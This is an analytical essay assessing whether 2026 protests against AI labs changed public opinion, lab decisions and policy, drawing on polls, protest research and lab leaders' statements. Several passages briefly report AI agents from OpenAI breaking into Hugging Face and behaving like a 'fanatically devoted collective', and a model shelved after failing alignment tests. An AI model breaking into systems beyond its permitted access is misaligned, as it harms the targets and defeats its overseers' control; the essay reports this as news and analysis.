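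Platformer's report differed mainly in letting protesters explain themselves. The reporter interviewed five of them at some length, but corrected common claims about how much water data centres use. OpenAI did not comment. The report still contained no single demand, because the protesters did not have one. They talked about surveillance, autonomous weapons, electricity, billionaires and extinction, and the reporter wondered whether this was a coalition at all, or only "the first draft" of a movement.

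A clear demand therefore seems to have mattered more than a friendly reporter. Two reports are weak evidence for this, but it makes sense because journalists can't report a demand that the protesters have not agreed on. Organisers can also make the paradigm harder for journalists to follow by not bringing things like robots to a march, since these can end up in the headline.

### What polls found in 2026

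Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a September poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). CBS News asked about slowing or stopping development in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). A broader poll in October by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos found that most Americans say AI is bad for society and oppose more data centres (ABC's report, carried by The Pulse of NH as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In the same poll, 67% rejected Trump's hands-off approach to AI, as reported by the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 (*美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*).

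| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults; margin of error 2.9 points | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AP-NORC | As above | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | Extremely or very important: about 80% |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Most want it slower, not stopped |
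| ABC, Post and Ipsos | Published 21 October; over 2,500 adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | Bad 57%, good 42% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | As above | Is the federal government doing enough to regulate AI? | Not enough: 67% |

These results are good news for people who want regulation, but less clearly so for people who want a pause, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might be satisfied with stricter testing. The CBS result bears most directly on the protesters' demands, and suggests that a ban like the one Stop AI wants would be unpopular. The public's view of a pause is harder to determine, because some respondents would probably count it as slowing down and others as stopping.

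Loose reporting can make support for a pause look stronger than it is. UA.News, summarising the broadcaster France 24, wrote that a significant share of Americans supported the October walkout's demand for a moratorium, but the only figure it gave was that 71% expect AI to cause job losses. Many of those people may prefer retraining, or a tax on the companies, to a moratorium.

Americans also worry more about AI hacking and job losses than about extinction. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, compared with 33% for human extinction. A third of the country is still a large share for a view that was recently fringe, but a campaign about jobs or hacking starts with about twice as many sympathisers.

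AP-NORC found that majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) think AI is moving too fast. Young adults are more likely to think so than older ones. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of adults under 30 gave that answer, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over.

Gallup has asked Americans for years how much confidence they have in large technology companies. The share with little or no confidence rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2025, and then to 41% in summer 2026, according to *Người Mỹ lo ngại về những tác động của Trí tuệ nhân tạo* ("Americans worry about the effects of artificial intelligence") in the Vietnamese newspaper Văn hóa. That share rose more in the last year than in the previous five. Gallup asked about technology companies in general, so respondents may also have had social media or online shopping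 in mind.

### Other reasons for the rise in concern

The sharp fall in confidence came in the year when protests against AI labs grew fastest, but the protests may not have caused it, because a lot else happened in the same months. Pointer's article on the AP-NORC poll also noted the July break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Far more people probably heard about either event than about any march.

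Lab leaders were also giving warnings. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that even the heads of frontier labs were calling for a slowdown. Chief executives who say their own products may be dangerous are hard to dismiss, because they would normally gain by saying the opposite. On the day of the September march, the New York Post also ran a story about King Charles warning AI leaders of existential dangers.

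Many people's worries come from their own lives. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night, and also mentioned the film *Terminator*. According to Văn hóa, 27% of American workers told Gallup they feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, twice as many as in 2017. Data centres had also become an issue in several midterm races, so candidates with large advertising budgets were talking about AI too.

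The timing of the polls also provides little evidence that the protests changed public opinion. The ABC poll appeared the day after the October walkout, so the interviewers had presumably finished before the walkout began. AP-NORC started its interviews a week after the September march, but that march was one of the year's smallest.

Frightening news may make people both more worried about AI and more likely to protest, as PauseAI's sign-up figures suggest. Concern and protest would then rise together even if the protests persuaded nobody.

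### Using rain to isolate the effect of a rally

Researchers who study other movements have the same difficulty. Conservative counties hold bigger conservative rallies and also elect more Republicans, so a link between rallies and votes is weak evidence that rallies change votes. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to get around this problem.

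They studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing taxes. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. People are less likely to attend a rally in the rain, and the organisers could not move the date to avoid it. The researchers compared counties that were about equally likely to have rain on an April day, but where it rained that day in some and not in others. Rain that day was unrelated to a county's politics, so it made rallies smaller in some counties effectively at random. The two groups of counties had voted alike in 2008, which supports the comparison.

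Rain cut attendance by 0.082% of a county's population, or roughly half. In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, Republican votes in the rainy counties were lower by 1.04% of the population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the number of votes lost for each missing protester:

1.04 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 12.7

The published estimate is 12.6, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 21. The rallies also seem to have changed opinions. About a year and a half later, strong support for the Tea Party was nearly 6 percentage points higher in districts where the weather had stayed dry. Members of Congress from those districts also voted more conservatively.

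Local newspapers published 20–25% less about the Tea Party in the week of a rained-out rally, so crowd size affects coverage. The difference mostly vanished in later weeks. Madestam and colleagues think personal contact mattered more than coverage, because people met at the rallies and then set up local groups. By their estimates, 100 extra protesters in 2009 produced about nine extra local organisers and brought 79 more people to the 2010 rallies.

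The method works only if rain affected votes through the rallies and in no other way. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon reviewed 289 studies that use weather like this and identified 194 possible violations of that condition. Rain affects many things, including travel and mood, and even modest side effects could overturn a number of published results. The Tea Party study is less vulnerable than most, because rain on one afternoon in April 2009 is unlikely to have changed votes in November 2010 except through the rallies. The estimate of 12.6 votes per protester is less certain than the basic finding, because it attributes the whole effect of rain to lower attendance, when rain may also have made the rallies shorter and duller for those who came.

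Protests would not explain the rise in concern about AI even if each protester had changed the minds of 12 others, which is a generous estimate. If 2,000 Americans joined the marches and walkouts of 2026, they would have persuaded 24,000 people at that rate, or about 0.01% of American adults. The fall in confidence that Gallup measured between 2025 and 2026 is equivalent to roughly 24 million adults.

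### Evidence from the 1960s and from recent movements

A protest's tactics can affect how reporters describe it. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) studied black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Non-violent protests led newspapers and members of Congress to talk about civil rights, while violence by protesters moved the discussion towards crime and order. Counties near non-violent protests gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6–2.5% more of the vote. For 1968, Wasow also used rainfall data to estimate the effect of violent protests, and found a 1.5–7.9% shift among white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide the presidential election.

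Civil rights organisers often protested in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news, and they chose Selma, Alabama, partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, though it fell almost as fast.

AI protesters can copy the planning but are unlikely to get the same results. Non-violent protest was most effective when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers and readers could see who was in the wrong. The police gave Stop AI's blockaders a chance to move before citing them, which is unlikely to cause public outrage.

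The most discouraging study for protesters is Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*. Earlier researchers had mostly picked famous movements, which may be famous because they succeeded. Gethin and Pons instead looked for every large surge of protest between 2017 and 2022 and found 14 with usable survey data, on subjects including guns, climate, immigration and women's rights. They tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys, one of which had nearly 500,000 interviews. They made three comparisons:

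- the whole country before and after each movement began;
- the same, but only for movements that organisers had planned in advance, such as the Women's Marches, so that no sudden event could explain a change;
- counties that had protests against counties that had none.

Most of the movements got people's attention. Tweets on the subject rose sharply on the first day and returned to normal after about ten days. But views on policy hardly changed. In the county comparison, Gethin and Pons could rule out an average change of more than one percentage point.

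The exception was the wave of protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. Liberal views on race rose by about 4 points nationwide, but Gethin and Pons could not rule out that the killing itself and the news about it caused the rise. Size does not explain the exception, since the first Women's March drew over four million people and had no consistent effect on opinion.

These results partly conflict with the Tea Party study, mainly over opinions rather than votes. Gethin and Pons's county comparison rules out changes in support for Donald Trump of more than 3 points, and dry weather in 2009 raised the Republican share of the vote by only about 1.6 points. The findings on opinions are harder to reconcile, because the Tea Party study's effect of nearly 6 points is far outside what Gethin and Pons found. One possible reason is that the 2009 rallies were the Tea Party's first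 large events, and many who attended went on to organise local groups and raise money. People who attend a very large march may be more likely to go home satisfied.

If so, the number of marchers who come to the next meeting matters more for AI campaigners than the number of people who read about the march. Even the smallest movements in Gethin and Pons's study had thousands of participants, so an American march of a few hundred will probably have no measurable effect on national opinion, though the group could still recruit a few dozen organisers from it.

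### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to test how the public reacts to AI protests or to the protesters' messages. The closest is probably *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), which mainly tests whether describing AI systems as if they were human changes what people think of them. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles. One group read a "Doomsday" packet about severe, large-scale risks, included to check whether a single reading session could shift opinions at all. That packet was about the risks rather than the protests, however, and a reader might accept a warning from a journalist but reject it from a protester chained to a door.

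Research on other protests offers a hypothesis to test. Wouters argues in *Getting Public Opinion on their Side?* that protesters win support when they appear diverse, worthy, united, numerous and committed. Protesters against AI labs have had trouble showing all five at once. The hunger strikers were plainly committed, but there were only three of them. Broad coalitions such as Irreplaceable's look diverse but not especially united.

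A useful experiment would assign people at random to read one of five news articles:

- one on an unrelated subject;
- one about an AI incident, such as the Hugging Face break-in, with no protest;
- one about the same incident and a march in response to it;
- one about the incident and a blockade;
- one about the incident and a hunger strike.

Comparing the last three groups with the second would separate the effect of the protest from that of the incident, which opinion polls cannot do. Researchers could also state the demand in only half of the protest articles to measure what is lost when reporters omit it. They should word the question about a pause precisely and repeat it a few weeks later, since attention to most protests fades within about ten days.

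Each group would need about 4,400 people for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, assuming opinion is evenly split and the significance level is the usual 5% (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,400). Five groups would need about 22,000 people, ten times as many as AP-NORC interviewed. Asking people's opinions beforehand, as the study of anthropomorphic language did, would reduce that number considerably.

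Even then, the experiment would show only how people react to an article after reading it, and most Americans never read about these protests. Organisers could learn more about the protests' reach by pairing similar cities before the next round of rallies, tossing a coin to decide which city in each pair gets one, and comparing local news stories, volunteer sign-ups and calls to legislators. With 20 cities they would detect only large effects, but the test would cost almost nothing, and a coin toss, unlike rain, can't affect anyone's mood or travel plans.

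## Have protests changed what the labs do?

Researchers can't randomly assign protests to frontier labs, and there are too few labs for a statistical comparison. The only way to judge whether a protest changed a lab's conduct is to look at particular decisions and estimate what the company would have done without the protest. On that basis, campaigners probably got Google DeepMind to reveal who had tested one of its models. The heads of the labs have also moved a long way towards slowing down, but other factors explain that better than the marches outside their offices do.

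### How to tell whether a protest mattered

The rally against OpenAI's Pentagon contract cannot have prompted the new wording, because the company had announced that wording a day earlier. Even when a protest comes before a change, the timing is weak evidence that the protest caused it, because some protest has preceded almost everything the labs have done since 2023.

A claim that a protest changed a lab's decision is more credible if there is a plausible way it could have done so. King (2011) noted that researchers usually think protests work by disrupting a target's resources and routines. A march on a Saturday disrupts very little at an AI lab, so it would have to work indirectly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) describes one way this might happen. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them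 to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He doesn't mention protesters there, but they could influence recruits, customers and the media.

Executives' explanations are also useful evidence, but an executive who had given in to protesters would have good reason to deny it, since admitting it would invite more protests. Statements the same person made before the protests began are harder to dismiss.

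Other events may explain a lab's decision better than protests do. In 2026 the labs were also dealing with serious accidents, share offerings and an approaching election. If a lab that protesters had not targeted made the same change at the same time, one of those events is the likelier cause. Protesters have targeted every leading lab at some point, so this comparison works only for specific complaints, such as a late safety report.

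It also matters how much a lab conceded, whatever the cause.

| Grade | What the lab does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Answers its critics without promising anything | Google's response to complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Statement | An executive publicly endorses the aim | Demis Hassabis's "I think so" about a universal pause |
| Written commitment | Publishes a promise that outsiders can check | Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators |
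| Changed conduct | Does something different | Anthropic's delay in training its next model |

A lab that reaches one grade may never reach the next. Pi and colleagues list strategic concession and delay among the ways organisations limit their accountability. They advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after an initial victory until the organisation has put it into practice.

### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

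At the Seoul summit in 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outside bodies, such as government safety institutes, took part in testing. The commitments were voluntary, as PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report, and within days offered it to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said the report was missing because the release was "experimental". According to TIME, Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. A model card describes a model and how the company tested it, and this one had only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations,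 which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June, according to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025).

PauseAI held its mock trial outside DeepMind on 30 June, so the protest cannot have caused either of the April documents. It probably did not influence the June report either. Google had said in May that a fuller report would come, and an AI governance expert had called the first model card "meager" and "worrisome". By the time the protesters arrived, most of the safety information that had been missing was public. They could still complain that it was late, and that Google would not say whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

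PauseAI UK took up these complaints in an open letter to Hassabis, which it published on 29 August after its members had emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The 60 parliamentarians who signed included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They asked Google to do three things:

- count a model as deployed from the moment the public can use it;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release;
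- name the government agencies and outside groups that tested each model, and say when they did so.

The signatories' request for a timetable suggests that the Seoul commitments set no clear deadline. Google could therefore argue that it published its report late without breaking its promise, though "experimental" is a poor excuse for a product with hundreds of millions of potential users. Its vagueness about outside testers is harder to defend, because it had explicitly promised to explain their role.

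Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the AI Security Institute. It promised none of the three things in the letter, but it disclosed more than it had before. It had not answered an earlier press enquiry about whether it had shared the model with governments. Now it told TIME that it had given the institute access, but only after the release. It also named three outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

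This disclosure is the campaign's best-supported result. TIME covered the letter, its reporter asked Google about it, and Google revealed part of what the signatories wanted to know. But Google was only answering a question, and the reporter deserves some of the credit. The answer also supported the campaigners' complaint, since testing a model after release is too late to stop the public from using a dangerous one.

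### Did the campaign change how Google tests its models?

A few months after the letter, Google gave the AI Security Institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. Google's launch announcement in November 2025 also mentioned the institute and the same three outside testers. PauseAI UK has cited the early access as one of its achievements. Google's conduct did change, in a way close to what the signatories asked for, which raises the question of how much more confident one should be that the campaign influenced the company.

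Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that the campaign influenced how Google tests its models. Suppose also that Google had an 80% chance of giving the institute early access if the campaign did influence it, and a 40% chance if it did not. These numbers are only illustrative. But the second should not be very low, because Google already worked with the institute and had reasons of its own to want expert testing before a launch. The reader's new estimate is then:

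(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.16 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 33%

The early access is twice as likely if the campaign influenced Google's testing as if it did not, which raises the estimated probability of influence from 20% to 33%. The campaign still probably had no influence. An internal email that mentioned the letter could raise the estimate much further, because such an email would be very unlikely to exist if the campaign had made no difference.

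OpenAI provides a rough comparison. In February 2025 it released a tool called Deep Research and, like Google, took 22 days to publish the safety report. In August it published one for GPT-5 on the day of release, even though PauseAI UK's campaign was about Google. Joseph Miller told TIME that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London, and that it was also concerned about apparent violations elsewhere. This makes the comparison fairer than if campaigners had picked the company with the worst record.

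The comparison suggests that a lab can start publishing safety reports more promptly without a campaign against it, but progress across the industry was uneven. Between those two releases, OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. When the letter came out, xAI had not yet published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Google might therefore have remained vague about its testers for longer if nobody had complained.

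### What lab leaders have said about a pause

In January 2026 the heads of two labs said slower progress might be better. By the end of November, one of them had delayed training his company's next model.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they said or did | Grade | Reason they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hassabis | Would advocate a pause if every company and country joined | Statement | To "get this right societally" |
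| January | Amodei | "Would prefer" a slower pace | Statement | It would be "better for the world" |
| June | Anthropic | A worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" | Statement | AI is speeding up AI research |
| July | Hassabis | Labs could coordinate a slowdown if a new standards body found major risks | Statement | The race is making AI more dangerous |
| September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | Labs cannot responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" | Statement | No lab has done enough on alignment and monitoring |
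| September | Amodei, then Altman | Slow the pace and admit outside evaluators | Written commitment to the evaluators | Amodei: faster progress and the Hugging Face break-in |
| November | Anthropic | Put off training its next model by at least six weeks | Changed conduct | To improve its safeguards |

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined in. He replied "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. His answer was close to what Michaël Trazzi had gone on hunger strike for four months earlier. Trazzi's open letter, quoted by Dazed, had asked Hassabis to promise a conditional pause covering the major AI companies "in the West and China". But Hassabis did not commit DeepMind to anything, and his condition was even harder to meet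 than Trazzi's because it covered every country.

Organisers have a reasonable case that the hunger strike helped. About two weeks before Davos, Trazzi announced a documentary about the strike in *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race* (2026) and wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the strike internally. If some of them raised the subject with Hassabis, he may have had an answer ready.

But Hassabis had been open to a pause since before PauseAI existed. In March 2022, in the DeepMind podcast episode *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis* (DeepMind, 2022), the presenter, Hannah Fry, asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". He answered "Potentially", and said he had always imagined that a different approach might be best as AI came closer to a "gray zone", according to the transcript excerpts in *DeepMind*. Elsewhere during the week of Davos, he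 also said that "it may be a good thing" if shortages of memory chips held the technology back, according to *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026).

Hassabis would therefore probably have given much the same answer without the hunger strike, so his answer is weak evidence of the strike's influence. The strike may have had more effect on the interviewer's question, which was worded much like Trazzi's demand. Several news outlets had reported that demand. If the interviewer had it in mind, the protest led Hassabis to say in public something he already believed. That would be a small success, but it is most of what Trazzi had asked for.

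In June, Anthropic published its statement in a report on how AI was speeding up AI development. The company warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human help. Pigman reported in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that the company wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but thought rivals would race ahead if only one company stopped. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic said a meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs" in several countries to agree.

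Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's office in March to ask for a conditional pause, so the protest could have influenced the June report. But Amodei had already said at Davos in January that he would prefer a slower pace and that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The June report repeated this position at greater length, with new evidence from inside the company.

Competitors and White House officials accused Anthropic of using safety to slow its rivals. This is possible, since a pause protects whoever is ahead when it begins. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a share offering, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before it called for a pause. But a company about to sell shares also takes a risk by saying that its main product may escape human control.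 The timing of the offering is therefore ambiguous evidence about Anthropic's motives, and it does not show that protesters influenced the company.

In July, Hassabis called for an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch. Semafor reported that his call followed Plan A, the researchers' proposal for international collaboration and a coordinated delay. The 30 days match the review period in an executive order Donald Trump signed in June. This suggests that Hassabis drew on discussions among researchers and officials. Protesters who marched past DeepMind's San Francisco office that month wanted him to commit to a conditional pause, which he did not do.

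### The September statements

OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development before its leaders called for a slower pace. Axios reported that the pause came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 6 September Pachocki published his warning about scaling at full speed. Two days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and on 12 September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

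Stop the AI Race marched to OpenAI and Anthropic on 17 September, five days too late to have influenced any of this. Its earlier marches could have contributed, but the executives gave other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had been convinced by how much faster AI had been improving since about the summer, and by the Hugging Face agents, which had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Altman said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Both explanations fit the timing well, because protesters had been asking for a pause for more than three years, whereas the break-in was recent and had happened at OpenAI itself.

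Amodei also denied that the early campaigners had been right, writing that pausing "made little sense" in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. The argument is coherent, since a pause then would have left researchers with only those weaker models to study, though an executive who had yielded to pressure might say the same to save face.

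The four endorsements should be treated as a single event, because Musk, Altman and Hassabis were all responding to Amodei. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 20% chance that protest mattered, and that each endorsement was twice as likely if it did. Doubling the odds once, from 1 to 4 to 1 to 2, would raise the probability to 33%. Doubling them four times, as if the endorsements were separate, would raise the odds to 4 to 1 and the probability to 80%.

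Political pressure was also strong that month. Berkowitz mentioned the midterm elections 51 days away, the unpopularity of data centres and legislators' sudden interest in restricting AI. He suggested that a voluntary slowdown might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others, and gave Bernie Sanders's push for a compulsory pause as the more extreme alternative. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, added that American labs were far enough ahead of China to slow down without losing their lead.

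Protesters may have contributed to some of this pressure. Local campaigns probably helped make data centres unpopular, and Sanders was asking for roughly what PauseAI wants. But most data-centre campaigners objected to electricity bills and water use, so their success would show that protest can force the industry to defend itself, but it wouldn't show that marches for a pause had persuaded anyone.

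If any protest directly influenced the September statements, it was most likely Coxon's resignation. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, noted that the chief executives reached their consensus after it. The resignation could have influenced them fairly directly, because Coxon worked for Amodei and legislators reacted within days. But Amodei had probably begun his 3,800-word essay, with its three-step plan, before Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected when he published it, and how quickly the others agreed, more than what he wrote.

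### From promises to delays

On 29 September six chief executives and senior leaders, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models, maintain internal teams to verify safety, submit to outside audits and have their boards oversee the process. *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary on the accord, objected that every signatory already had such controls. The accord is a written commitment, but its 308 words include no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, so outsiders would struggle to show that a company had broken it.

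Anthropic went further on its own. By 30 November it had begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. It had also delayed the release of a new model and put off the first stage of training for another by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would roughly halve a three-month lead.

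The delay is the closest any lab has come to doing what the marchers want, but Anthropic does not appear to have made it because of them. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He was also under pressure from inside the company. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, described employees at Anthropic and OpenAI who thought their strongest models were too dangerous to release, and some who wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees knew much more about the models than the protesters did, and their employers needed their work.

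Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an essay the same day arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Neither statement committed a lab to anything. Labs may well prefer to ask governments for limits because a law would bind their rivals too, but asking also lets them carry on until the law exists.

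### Decisions that went the other way

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. It removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if it stopped while less careful developers carried on.

Anthropic withdrew its written commitment less than six months after Guido Reichstadter fasted outside its office for 30 days, which is strong evidence against the idea that protest steadily pushes labs towards a pause. The withdrawal is a clear defeat for Reichstadter, who wanted Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. It is less of a setback for Trazzi, who never asked a lab to stop alone, but Anthropic did not replace the old promise with a firm one to stop if the others did.

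A company's promises are also an imperfect guide to its behaviour. Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. To judge whether a lab is slowing down, campaigners should probably pay more attention to training dates than to policy documents, although they can cite a written policy when the company speeds up again.

The labs also kept releasing products after their leaders had called for a slower pace. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* listed two new Claude models released between 28 September and 7 October, along with new products from OpenAI and Google. Some of these releases are weak evidence of hypocrisy. Claude Haiku 5.5 is a small model whose main attraction is its running cost, about 75% lower than the previous version's, and Amodei had said that pacing did not mean halting progress. OpenAI's release of the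 more powerful GPT-6.2 Astra in November is harder to reconcile with a slowdown.

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an important model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads the company's safety work, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. This was a costly change of conduct at the company protesters had targeted most, and the news came eleven days after a march to its offices.

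Jain's explanation fits the facts better than pressure from the marchers does. The problem was specific to one model, and OpenAI released a successor within two months, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to satisfy people who wanted it to stop. Public concern may have made OpenAI set stricter standards in the first place, but the Hugging Face break-in gave it a more obvious reason. Campaigners now march on OpenAI so often that almost any safety decision it makes will come soon after a protest, so a protest can easily seem effective by coincidence.

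### Whether protests lower a company's value

Executives would have another reason to concede if protests made investors nervous. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule tested this in 2007, using 342 protests against American companies that The New York Times had reported between 1962 and 1990. They first estimated how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market, using the 239 days before the period they were studying. They could then calculate the part of each day's return that the market did not explain:

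abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the company's usual return when the market is flat, and β is how strongly its shares follow the market. King and Soule added up the abnormal returns from 20 days before each protest to five days after it. On average, shares fell about 1% further than expected. When they left out cases where the company had other important news, such as a takeover or layoffs, this gap was 0.4%.

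Starting the count 20 days before a protest allows for investors who heard about it in advance, but it may also include their reaction to whatever scandal provoked the protest. Counting only the day of the protest and the day before reduces this problem and gives an average fall of about 0.3%. All the protests in the sample had appeared in a national newspaper, so protests that the press ignored presumably had a smaller average effect.

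Neither the size of the crowd nor a boycott made a detectable difference, but press coverage did. Each extra paragraph in The New York Times was associated with a further fall of about 0.1 percentage points, and King told BYU News that extensive coverage was the most powerful weapon protesters had. Protests about labour or consumer issues did much more damage than protests about other subjects. Companies that had already received a lot of coverage were harmed less.

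These findings offer little encouragement to people protesting about existential risk. The leading labs are among the most heavily covered companies in the world, so investors probably learn nothing new from a march. Extinction also isn't a labour or consumer issue as the study defines those terms, though lost jobs and chatbots in schools may be.

Ownership weakens the effect further at some labs. OpenAI has no public share price, and Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Its private investors can examine its accounts and have little reason to change their valuation after a protest. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI to SpaceX, so even a protest that seriously worried investors about either lab might hardly affect the parent company's shares.

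Anthropic has been easier to pressure in this way since its shares began trading in mid-November 2026. If the company is worth $1 trillion, a 0.3% fall in its share price would cost shareholders $3 billion. But nobody could tell whether a protest had caused the fall, because the shares can move much further than that for other reasons. They rose by more than 10% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delays. Part of that rise was a recovery from a slide the week before, and one day's trading proves very little, but investors evidently did not panic at the prospect of Anthropic slowing down. If they continue to tolerate such delays, executives will find it harder to argue that shareholders would never let them slow down.

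## Have protests changed law and policy?

Only governments can make all the labs slow down, though investors may let one do so. By early December 2026, no government had granted any of the protesters' main demands. Several had moved towards regulating frontier AI, mostly after cyberattacks and warnings from lab insiders. Campaigners against data centres have won much more, usually by persuading a local council to refuse permission to build.

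| Demand | Who could grant it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A local AI emergency | San Francisco's mayor and supervisors | No sign of a declaration |
| A freeze on frontier development | Congress and the president | A bill with little chance of passing |
| A treaty banning superintelligence | Donald Trump and Xi Jinping | Talks, a channel for reporting incidents and an understanding on military AI |
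| British rules, and a treaty with Britain as convener | The UK government | A cabinet committee and a plan to seek a global agreement in 2027 |

### An emergency in San Francisco

On 17 September, Stop the AI Race asked San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, and its Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency, Africanews reported. They do not seem to have done so. A Californian mayor can declare an emergency in a day, but state law requires "extreme peril" to people or property in the city, and the supervisors must approve the declaration within a week.

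San Francisco has interpreted that power broadly before. In December 2021, Mayor London Breed declared an emergency over drug overdoses in the Tenderloin district. But that declaration mainly let the city bypass its own planning and contracting rules, which is much easier than stopping a lawful business. Even closing the labs' offices might achieve little, because software companies kept operating from their employees' homes when the city ordered most workplaces to shut in March 2020.

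### A federal freeze

One bill in Congress would do roughly what the marchers want. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had safety rules in place. Companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

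A summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the AGI that Stop AI wants to ban.

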